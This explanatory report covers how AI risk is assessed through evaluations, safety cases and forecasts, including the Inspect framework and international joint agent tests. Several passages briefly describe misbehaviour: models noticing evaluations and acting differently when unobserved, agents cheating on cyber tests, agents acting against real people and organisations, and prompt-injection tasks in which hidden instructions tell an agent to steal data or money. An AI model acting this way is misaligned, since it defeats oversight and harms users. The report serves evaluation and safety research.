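# Shared tools for judging AI risk: evaluations, safety cases and forecasts

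## What evaluations, safety cases and forecasts are, and which parts can be shared

AI developers, governments and independent researchers use three tools to judge how dangerous an advanced AI system is. An evaluation is a test of an AI system under stated conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A forecast is an estimate of something not yet known, such as the year in which a model will first pass a given test. All three take skilled labour, and organisations often repeat each other's work. Shared methods are still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

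### The parts of an evaluation

The simplest evaluation consists of an input to a model and a rule for scoring the output. Evaluating agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal, requires more parts, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names most of them. A task is a single problem with a condition for success. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. An agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together, so the same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold.

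The grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether an answer or action counts as a success. Programs cost little to run and give repeatable results, but they reject good answers that their programmers did not foresee. Language models handle open-ended work better, but their judgments vary and have to be checked against human ones. Anthropic reports that in one test about booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had in mind.

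Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. This can conflict with comparing models fairly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring every model by the same criteria but fitting prompts and settings to the purpose of the test. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly gives little information about what it could do. The guide also recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting scores on another, because tuning them on the final questions inflates the result.

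The method of counting successes also matters. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, while the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, these are 98% and 42%. The 98% is the relevant figure for someone worried about attackers, who need only one success, while the 42% is relevant to a company that wants its booking agent to work for every customer.

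Evaluations also differ in what they measure. A capability test measures what a system can do. A propensity test measures how likely it is to behave in a certain way, such as lying or going beyond its assignment. A safeguard test measures how well protections, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, hold up against people who try to get round them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, places tests of maximum capability before the developer adds guardrails, and safeguard tests afterwards. A refusal spoils a capability test because it hides what the model could have done, but it is the desired outcome of a safeguard test. The Forum also describes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group that uses it with a group that has, for example, only web search.

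Propensity tests are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The International Network warns that a model which never mentions the test may still have noticed it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam writes that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence on safety the industry has.

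### Safety cases and forecasts

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted it after a series of accidents cast doubt on the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Under this proposal, a developer states the safety objective, the setting in which its argument holds, the argument that the system meets the objective, and the evidence. The developer must explain why the tests passed and procedures followed show that the risk is acceptable, not just list them. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe.

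The argument replaces broad claims with narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. For example, "This model cannot help cyberattackers" is too broad to test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might instead claim that the model fails a particular set of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities. This narrower claim supports the broad one only if the tasks and test conditions resemble real attacks, so the developer must also state and defend that assumption. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, such as the evaluators having given the model too little computing time.

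Goemans and colleagues distinguish claims of inability (the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards), control (it could not do it with the safeguards in place) and trustworthiness (it could do it but consistently will not). Capability tests are relevant to claims of inability, safeguard tests to claims of control, and propensity tests to claims of trustworthiness.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case requires the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to stay below one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a limit because, they argue, nobody can yet measure AI risk reliably against one. Declining seems more honest for now, but it leaves reviewers with a lot to interpret.

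Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. They argue that confidence in aviation comes from engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests as one step among many. AI safety cases mostly begin when a finished model is ready for release and rest on the developer's failure to find problems. The objection is strongest against inability arguments, whose main evidence is a model's failure in tests. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

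A forecast gives a probability or a quantity, a date, and a rule for deciding afterwards whether it was right. "AI will soon be able to hack companies" is too vague to count as a forecast. "No model released in 2026 will take over this test network" has a date and a rule, and a forecaster can attach a probability to it.

### One example: help with cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built such a network, called Zero Energy. It simulates a company's network, with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on it. The models started on a single machine without login details for the company's systems. They had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of an administrator in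 the research division. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This is strong evidence about a narrow question. The attack was easier than it would be against a real company because nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' defences was off, and a router fault let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, the models were limited by having no human to steer them, and AISI thinks that better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve the results. It therefore calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

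After this result, OpenAI could no longer claim in a safety case that either Astra model is unable to break into a network like this one. It would have to argue from its safeguards, which Zero Energy did not test because AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI could still make an inability claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, though an obvious defeater is that a better scaffold might have changed the outcome. The result also doesn't address a claim that Goemans and colleagues treat as basic, that a model does not raise an amateur to the level of a trained apprentice, because AISI measured what the models did alone and not how much they would help a human attacker.

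An inability claim can also go out of date, so a safety case built on one needs a forecast. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and requires a new safety case once the margin is used up. AISI's own record shows how hard such margins are to set. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Without a stated probability, though, one miss doesn't show whether AISI was badly overconfident.

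In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, in expert working time, that models complete 80% of the time within a fixed computing budget. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026. Going from 16 minutes, AISI's figure for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, to eight hours would take about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster. Soon after the February estimate, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks rated at eight hours or more, every time. Six tasks are weak evidence for any trend. AISI also says that its fitted curve is not a prediction, so anyone who extends it to a date is making their own forecast.

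### Which parts are public goods

Economists call something a public good when one party's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish stocks are open to all, but fishing depletes them. A satellite network can serve many users at once, but its operator can exclude people, so economists call it a club good. An oil reserve is depleted by use, and its owner can exclude others.

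Published evaluation code is close to a pure public good. Any number of laboratories can use Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, without leaving less of it for others. Someone still has to maintain the code, and a company benefits from that work whether or not it contributes. This temptation to free-ride is an argument for public funding. Blomquist and colleagues expect it to leave safety work underfunded, because a company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit.

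Whoever holds hazardous evaluation questions has to keep them from most people, because an answer key on how to make a pathogen more dangerous is itself dangerous. Such questions are a club good, shared within a small circle of trusted users. Difficult tasks with a reliable grader pose a milder version of this problem, because a developer can use them to train a model in the skill they test. Blomquist and colleagues describe a general tension between sharing safety advances and spreading risky capabilities.

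A secret test set can also become less useful as more people use it, because each new holder adds a chance of a leak. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model's score rises without any gain in skill. This problem is known as contamination. NIST has designed a testing programme to address it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme tests models on data they could not have seen in advance. Publishing the data would give more people access to it but would invalidate the test.

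### Software, tasks, results and judgments

Organisations can share four things, each of which requires more trust from the recipient than the one before. Software requires the least, because the recipient can read the code, run it and look for errors. The International Network recommends common frameworks partly because they make it easier for others to repeat a result.

The recipient of a set of tasks also has to believe that the tasks measure what their authors claim (construct validity) and that the model has not trained on them. Reading the tasks helps with the first but not much with the second. Some faults appear only when the tasks are run. Anthropic cites tasks in a public coding test that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the grader checked one particular location. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the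 task is more likely to be broken than too hard for the model.

Anyone who relies on another evaluator's results has to trust work they did not see. The evaluator chose the version of the model, the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, and the recipient may lack the access or the money to repeat the run. Others know about the router fault in Zero Energy because AISI disclosed it. Developers' own reports often give few details of how they reached their results, according to NPR. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and record every setting, which lets others check a result without running it again. Evaluators can also share the work. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, issued a joint assessment of one model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

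A judgment adds a view about what to do, and two careful people can reach different judgments from the same result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that Zero Energy did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, Help Net Security notes. But it still advised companies to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. That advice depends on how likely the centre thinks real attacks are and how it weighs the cost of new defences against the cost of a breach. Anyone who adopts a judgment also accepts how the judge weighed such factors, which may reflect the judge's own interest in the outcome. The clearest example is a developer judging its own model safe enough to sell.

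*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that common tests would save companies money, particularly if governments in different regions accepted the same ones. But developers have good reasons to prefer their own tests. They know which prompts and scaffolds suit their models, and a shared test may not fit the languages or uses that matter to their customers. Outside testing can also expose proprietary information. Buhl and colleagues see it as an advantage of safety cases that developers can choose their own methods, since methods go out of date quickly and developers have the most expertise. This freedom also lets a company pick tests that it expects to pass. The International Network's advice suggests a compromise, in which developers elicit performance in their own way but submit the output to a common grader.

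## Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations

Inspect is a software framework for testing language models. AISI released it in May 2024, and anyone can use or change the code for free. Inspect includes connections to more than 20 model providers, tools for agents and a standard record of every run, so evaluators can spend more of their time on the test itself.

### From prompt to logged score

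*Inspect*, AISI's front page for the framework, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table that pairs each prompt with a correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer. It can simply send the prompt to the model and collect the reply, or it can be a complete agent scaffold. "Scorer" is Inspect's name for the grader.

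Suppose an agent has to find a secret string, known as a flag, in a file on a server. Inspect reads the prompt and the correct flag from the dataset and starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds the server. It sends the model the prompt and a description of the available tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command. Inspect runs it inside the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The scorer then compares the submitted string with the correct flag.

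Inspect writes all of this to a log file. The log records the model's name, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the replies are), the solver, the limits, the number of repetitions, and every message and tool call. It also includes the versions of the test and the software, as Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows. It can't capture changes the provider makes, so if a company updates a model without renaming it, two logs with identical settings may describe different models.

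Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a crashed sandbox or a grader that returns no verdict. AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates these failures from wrong answers because the two affect the score's denominator differently. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and fails 30, and the software crashes on the other 10. The score is 60% if crashes count as wrong answers and 67% if they are excluded.

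### Exchanging logs instead of scores

Another evaluator can learn much more from a log than from a score. With a command described in AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, they can apply a different scorer to a saved log without running the model again. By default, Inspect writes the new scores to a separate file and leaves the original log unchanged. Anyone who suspects that a grader rejected correct answers can therefore check by rescoring the log, but trying a better prompt or a larger budget requires a new run.

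Logs also make comparisons between models more precise, because they hold a score for every question. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends comparing two models question by question. If *d* is the difference between their scores on a question, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of *d* divided by √*N*, where *N* is the number of questions.

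For example, suppose model A gets 70% of 400 questions right and model B gets 66%. Calculated from these totals alone, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −2.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so B might be the better model. But suppose the logs show that the models differed on only 40 questions, of which A got 28 right and B got 12. The interval then narrows to about 0.9 to 7.1 points, so A is probably better on questions of this kind.

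Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of trusted logs, so that organisations stop paying to reproduce each other's results. But a log contains the test's questions and often its answers, so logs from secret or hazardous tests would need the same restrictions as the questions.

### Inspect Evals and its checks

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for the framework. Before it existed, researchers who wanted to run a published benchmark often had to rely on unmaintained code from the original paper. AISI counts each separately runnable test to reach its total of over 200 evaluations. These come from more than 120 implementations, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, since one benchmark can have several variants. The tests cover areas such as coding, cybersecurity, scientific knowledge and resistance to misuse.

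Until May 2026, the maintainers accepted code from contributors and checked it themselves. Many contributors were volunteers who worked in five-week groups under a project manager. Abbas and colleagues describe a process in which contributors wrote a plan, a manager and a peer reviewed it, and automated tests checked the code. Reviewers also read logs to check that frontier models or humans could complete the tasks. The new implementation then had to reproduce published scores to within 5%. Larger gaps were fairly common, because benchmark authors often leave out details such as the sampling temperature.

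This last check was weaker than it sounds because contributors often saved money by running only a random part of the benchmark, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the questions. On 100 pass-or-fail questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. If the limit means five points, a correct implementation would fail the check about a third of the time, and one with a fault that shifted scores by five points would pass about half the time.

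On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to a fixed version of it. The maintainers say that keeping everything in one package had caused software conflicts, and that checking every submission thoroughly took too much work. Automated checks now confirm that the code is public, that the fixed version exists and that the entry isn't a duplicate. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, Anthropic's Claude then reviews whether the test looks runnable, matches its description and avoids security problems such as stealing passwords.

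None of these checks compares scores with the original benchmark. The older quality standards are now optional for new entries, although the maintainers plan to show users how well each entry meets them. This makes it easier to share a test but leaves users to do more of the checking. By November 2026, the maintainers accepted changes to the older code only from approved contributors and asked everyone else to report faults by uploading logs, according to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

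### When implementations disagree

AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run on Inspect, reports one case in which a reimplemented test gave different results from the original. The test, RExBench, measures how well agents can extend existing AI research. On one task, the same model with the same scaffold succeeded in all three runs of the new implementation and in two of three runs of the original. A difference of one run could easily be chance. On the other task, the model succeeded every time in both versions.

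The catalogue contains stronger evidence that one benchmark name can refer to different tests. It lists two implementations of DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems. In one, the model generates an answer, while in the other it runs as an agent. The catalogue also lists two versions of Frontier-CS, a set of open-ended computer science problems, one with 238 problems and the other with 172. An evaluator who reports only "a score on Frontier-CS using Inspect" leaves out the important detail of which version they ran.

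Small differences in settings can matter just as much. For example, the original benchmark might limit an agent to 100 steps, each consisting of a reply and a tool's output. If the new implementation sets a limit of 100 messages instead, the agent gets about half as many turns. Scores on long tasks will drop most, with no error to alert the evaluator.

Inspect Evals uses version numbers to flag changes of this sort in its own code. Each test has a number and a letter, such as 4-B, according to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*. The number rises when a change may make new scores incomparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to run the test differently. MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, reached version 4-B in February 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*. An evaluator with logs from versions 3 and 4 can look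 up what changed and, if necessary, rerun the older version.

### Tools for reading transcripts

The transcript of an agent run can fill dozens of pages, and the final score doesn't show why the agent succeeded or failed. AISI released Scout, a program for analysing transcripts. Evaluators use it to search large numbers of them for particular events, such as a refusal or a broken tool. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the steps in this analysis.

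*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can make a capable model look weak. Transcripts can also reveal that a score is too high. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the American institute used AI-assisted analysis to find and fix cheating in its own tests. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Blog*.

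AISI added Transect in October 2026. The tool helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Checking matters because an AI system that summarises transcripts can make mistakes.

Other additions help evaluators run tests. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, from August 2025, helps them isolate agents, though AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. The Engineering Playbook, from June 2026, describes the wider system AISI has built around Inspect. The system's five layers cover the evaluation framework, the isolation of risky code, connections to model providers, researchers' working environment, and the computing power needed to run large models. AISI says most evaluation teams build such systems from scratch and rarely document them.

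### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually run every question a fixed number of times, even after the result has become clear. AISI's optstop instead stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. After each batch of results, it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the model's success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses a probability of 97%. If θ_L and θ_U are the ends of the interval, testing stops when

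θ_U − θ_L < δ.

With δ = 0.05, this means an interval less than five percentage points wide. optstop applies the rule both to repeated attempts at one question and to the whole set of questions, using a hierarchical model similar to AISI's earlier HiBayES. It also stops when more data barely narrow the interval. If neither condition holds, the test runs to its planned end.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Nearly all had 2,000 planned trials, from 200 questions with ten attempts each. He completed every run and then calculated where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

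These savings may not carry over to the most expensive tests. An agent evaluation might have 20 tasks and three attempts at each, which leaves much less to cut. Savings were also smaller on pass-or-fail tests, which include many agent tasks, than on tests with continuous scores. AISI's *Optimal stopping* argues that dropping even a few long trials can still save a lot.

Early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If optstop estimates a success rate below 1%, it therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ. Under a simple model with a uniform prior and equally hard questions, if every attempt fails, the interval narrows to five percentage points after about 70 attempts and to one point after about 350. The safeguard can therefore delay stopping considerably, but a model that succeeds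 on average once in 500 attempts would still have about an even chance of showing no success in 350.

The main experiment didn't test this safeguard, because the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately. In another simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so a narrow interval can still miss the true rate. optstop also needs questions in random order, which Inspect offers but doesn't turn on by default. These drawbacks seem acceptable for ordinary comparisons between models. Evaluators who want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability have more reason to finish the planned run.

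### Who uses Inspect, and who pays for it

Two outside evaluators have described their use of Inspect in statements that AISI published. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. AISI says that companies and other government institutions also use Inspect, but it doesn't name the institutions or any developer of frontier models.

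In a 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the Inspect Evals collection, listed AISI, CAISI, METR and the research institute RAND as users. In the same request, Michael Schmatz of AISI states that CAISI based its version of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench on the code in Inspect Evals.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar open-source toolkit called Moonshot. It combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted outputs. Its web interface lets companies test their applications with little programming. Inspect requires more programming, since users normally write evaluations in Python, but it gives them more control over agents and sandboxes.

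AISI pays for much of the work on these tools. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, but it still needs staff to review changes and fix faults. AISI hired Arcadia Impact to maintain Inspect Evals, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, has since taken over maintenance.

Money was short despite the prominent users. For September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from AISI, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, though it had asked for enough to employ three. It requested another $50,000 from donors and warned that most reviews and bug fixes would nearly stop without it. Donors covered the gap, but one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. This looks like the free-rider problem that Blomquist and colleagues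 describe.

### How far common software makes results comparable

Inspect gives evaluators a common format and procedure, so two institutes can run the same code on the same questions and read each other's logs. But each institute still chooses the prompt, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget. If one gives an agent ten times as many tokens as the other, their scores won't be comparable even though they used the same software. Agreeing on a budget would only partly solve this, because AISI has found that tests with fixed budgets can underestimate agents, especially newer ones.

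The same problem arises with prompts. The maintainers of Inspect Evals chose not to tune prompts to individual models, for consistency, though Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this can still favour some models. Scores from untuned prompts are weak evidence in a safety case that a model lacks a capability.

Abbas and colleagues also warn that a shared collection could become a single point of failure, with errors in one implementation reaching everyone who uses it. If two institutes run the same faulty code, their agreement will make the wrong result look more reliable, whereas separately written code might have produced a disagreement that exposed the bug. The concern is not just theoretical, because CAISI has used code from Inspect Evals for Cybench, although Arcadia Impact reports no error in that implementation.

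In 2025, staff at AISI and CAISI told Arcadia Impact about other faults, including crashes, badly configured tools and cheating that went unnoticed. Some evaluations stopped working when a widely used Hugging Face software library moved to version 4.0. Such updates can also change how an evaluation behaves without stopping it, which is worse because the user may not notice. Many users didn't trust the implementations and ran their own checks, which used up some of the effort that sharing should have saved.

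The framework itself has needed similar repairs. AISI's list of changes includes a fix for a function that could miss samples when reading a log, and another for agents' commands that could bypass transcript recording. A third prevents Inspect from loading files named in a log when someone edits or recovers the log, which is a sensible precaution if it came from an untrusted source.

Separate frameworks would have bugs too, and fewer people would be looking for them. So the case for sharing a framework is still strong, provided evaluators keep their logs. When someone finds a fault, evaluators can use the version numbers in old logs to identify which results came from the affected software. If the fault was in the scorer, they can correct those results by grading the saved answers again. If it was in the prompt, the tools or the sandbox, they have to repeat the test, which may be impossible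 if the developer has withdrawn the model.

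## Government institutes running the same tests

Shared software lets two institutes run the same test, but they may still get different results. The main group of governments working on this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began under another name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. CAISI founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

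Members have run three joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an earlier one, which examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The third tested agents instead of chatbots, and every member except the US took part. AISI first reported on it in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full account. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents rather than rank models, so the report identifies the models only by letter.

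### Fraud and data leaks in nine languages

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes adapted 156 tasks, most of them from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, a malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was honest, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money (a prompt injection). In the rest, the user had overlooked a risk, such as a password in one of the tweets they asked the agent to post.

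Singapore ran the tasks once in each language on two agents, a larger closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B). Human annotators and two other language models (C and D) graded the transcripts. By the human grades, Model A passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of about 23%.

These numbers reflect competence as well as safety. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, but failed if it refused an honest one or couldn't operate its tools. In English, about 30% of the honest tasks ended in such execution failures. Incompetence could also raise the score. Model B's pass rate on leak tasks was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which studied the Farsi results, suspects that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects models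 to become less safe in the language as they become more capable.

Model C disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. If a grader is wrong on 25% of tasks, the pass rate is off by 25 percentage points if all the errors go the same way, and correct if they cancel out. Here they often didn't cancel out, because the model graders were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, the model graders classed a user's request for the agent to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. But in Mandarin both graders were stricter than the annotators, so a single correction for leniency wouldn't work across languages.

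The human grades were not a perfect standard either. Annotators disagreed about whether some actions were harmful, such as sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some marked unclear cases as impossible to grade, while others chose pass or fail. The report also gives slightly different figures for Model A's pass rate in English, with 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi and 60% in the chapter on French.

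### Hacking tasks under varied settings

AISI led the cybersecurity tests, which used two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests on two openly released models, E and F. The standard settings were ten attempts at each task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. Each institute then changed different settings to see which affected the results.

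To separate the effects, the institutes used HiBayES, AISI's framework for analysing evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models. Such models usually describe the chance of success, *p*, on a scale of log-odds. In simplified form, the model they chose was

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = benchmark + task + model + settings + (model × temperature).

Each term raises or lowers the log-odds of success. For example, if a setting adds 1, a 20% chance of success becomes about 40%. The last term lets temperature affect the two models differently.

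The model is hierarchical because it groups tasks by benchmark. If an agent solves a task in one attempt out of ten, HiBayES moves its estimate of the success rate from 10% towards the level typical of that benchmark. The more attempts there are, the smaller this adjustment. A beta-binomial distribution then links *p* to the number of successes, allowing that number to vary more than it would if each attempt were a coin flip. For each setting, the analysis started with a normal prior centred on zero, which treats no effect as most likely, and used the data to produce a 95% credible interval.

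The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, while prompts and tools had no significant effect. Higher temperatures made Model E worse but left Model F about the same. On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by about 39%, even though the model tried more than twice as many distinct commands. (The report's key findings list Model F as the one that declined, apparently by mistake.) The comparison between the models wasn't entirely fair, because only Model F was restricted to the 64 most likely tokens at each step. Two institutes can therefore use the same temperature and still sample differently.

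The test of tools was weak because the institutes removed either the command-line tool or the Python tool but left both programs installed. The agents soon began running Python from the command line, or commands from within Python. This used more tokens, and Model F's token use on Intercode rose to many times the baseline without its Python tool.

Doubling Model E's token limit to five million barely improved its Cybench score, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Model F, which often stopped early, ran out in 19% of its failed attempts. Model E's extra tokens mostly went to repetition. In the transcripts, it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next at some point in 55% of its attempts.

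Some failures came from the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which the agents worked. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both agents failed all ten attempts at one task, and the transcripts showed an agent trying to download a file that an ordinary browser could reach but the virtual machine couldn't. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". A keyword search can raise false alarms, and a stronger agent might have worked around many of the faults, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

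### Why more attempts added little

Ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks make 400 attempts. That sounds like a lot of data, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *m* the number of attempts at each, and *p* the overall success rate. Let *ρ* measure how far the outcome depends on the task, from 0 (every task is equally hard) to 1 (the agent always solves a given task or always fails it). The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

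√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/(*Nm*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) ].

Suppose the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts. If *ρ* = 0, all 400 attempts are independent and the standard error is √(0.16/400), or 2 percentage points. If *ρ* = 1, every attempt at a given task has the same result, so there are only 40 independent observations and the standard error is √(0.16/40), or about 6 points.

Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. With *ρ* = 0.5, the standard error is 6.3 points after one attempt per task, 4.9 after five and 4.7 after ten, and no number of attempts can bring it below 4.5. This probably explains why Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Adding tasks reduces the error more. Five attempts at each of 80 tasks take the same 400 attempts as ten at each of 40, but the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

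Extra attempts still help detect rare successes. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten. On Intercode, Model E had mixed results across attempts on 49% of tasks, and Model F on 57%, so a single attempt at each task would have given the wrong impression of what they could do on many tasks.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

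Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory measures the same thing again in the same way. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories do it. If *σ*_r² is the variance within a laboratory and *σ*_L² is the variance between laboratories, the variance relevant to reproducibility is

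*σ*_R² = *σ*_r² + *σ*_L².

A laboratory can have excellent repeatability but poor reproducibility. For example, a laboratory whose sandbox always blocks the internet will get the same low score every time, while a laboratory with a working connection will get a higher score.

The ten attempts per task in the joint exercise give some information about repeatability, but the exercise didn't measure reproducibility, even though several institutes took part. Singapore ran all the main tests on fraud and data leaks, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks and graded transcripts. Three institutes ran the cyber tests, but each varied different settings, and the main results compare models and settings, not institutes. The HiBayES model had no term for which institute ran a test, so a difference between institutes could have appeared as the effect of a setting.

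A fairly simple direct check would be for each institute to run the standard settings on the same 40 tasks and publish its own score. Because the tasks are identical, chance error would come only from the attempts, and would be at most 2 points per institute at a 20% success rate. Two institutes with equivalent set-ups would then differ by more than about 5.5 points only once in 20 comparisons. A larger gap would suggest a difference in software, hosting or settings. Three institutes would be enough to spot a large discrepancy but too few to estimate *σ*_L precisely. The check would also miss shared faults, such as an error in CAISI's version of Cybench, which the cyber tests used.

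### Joint and separate assessments of Chinese models

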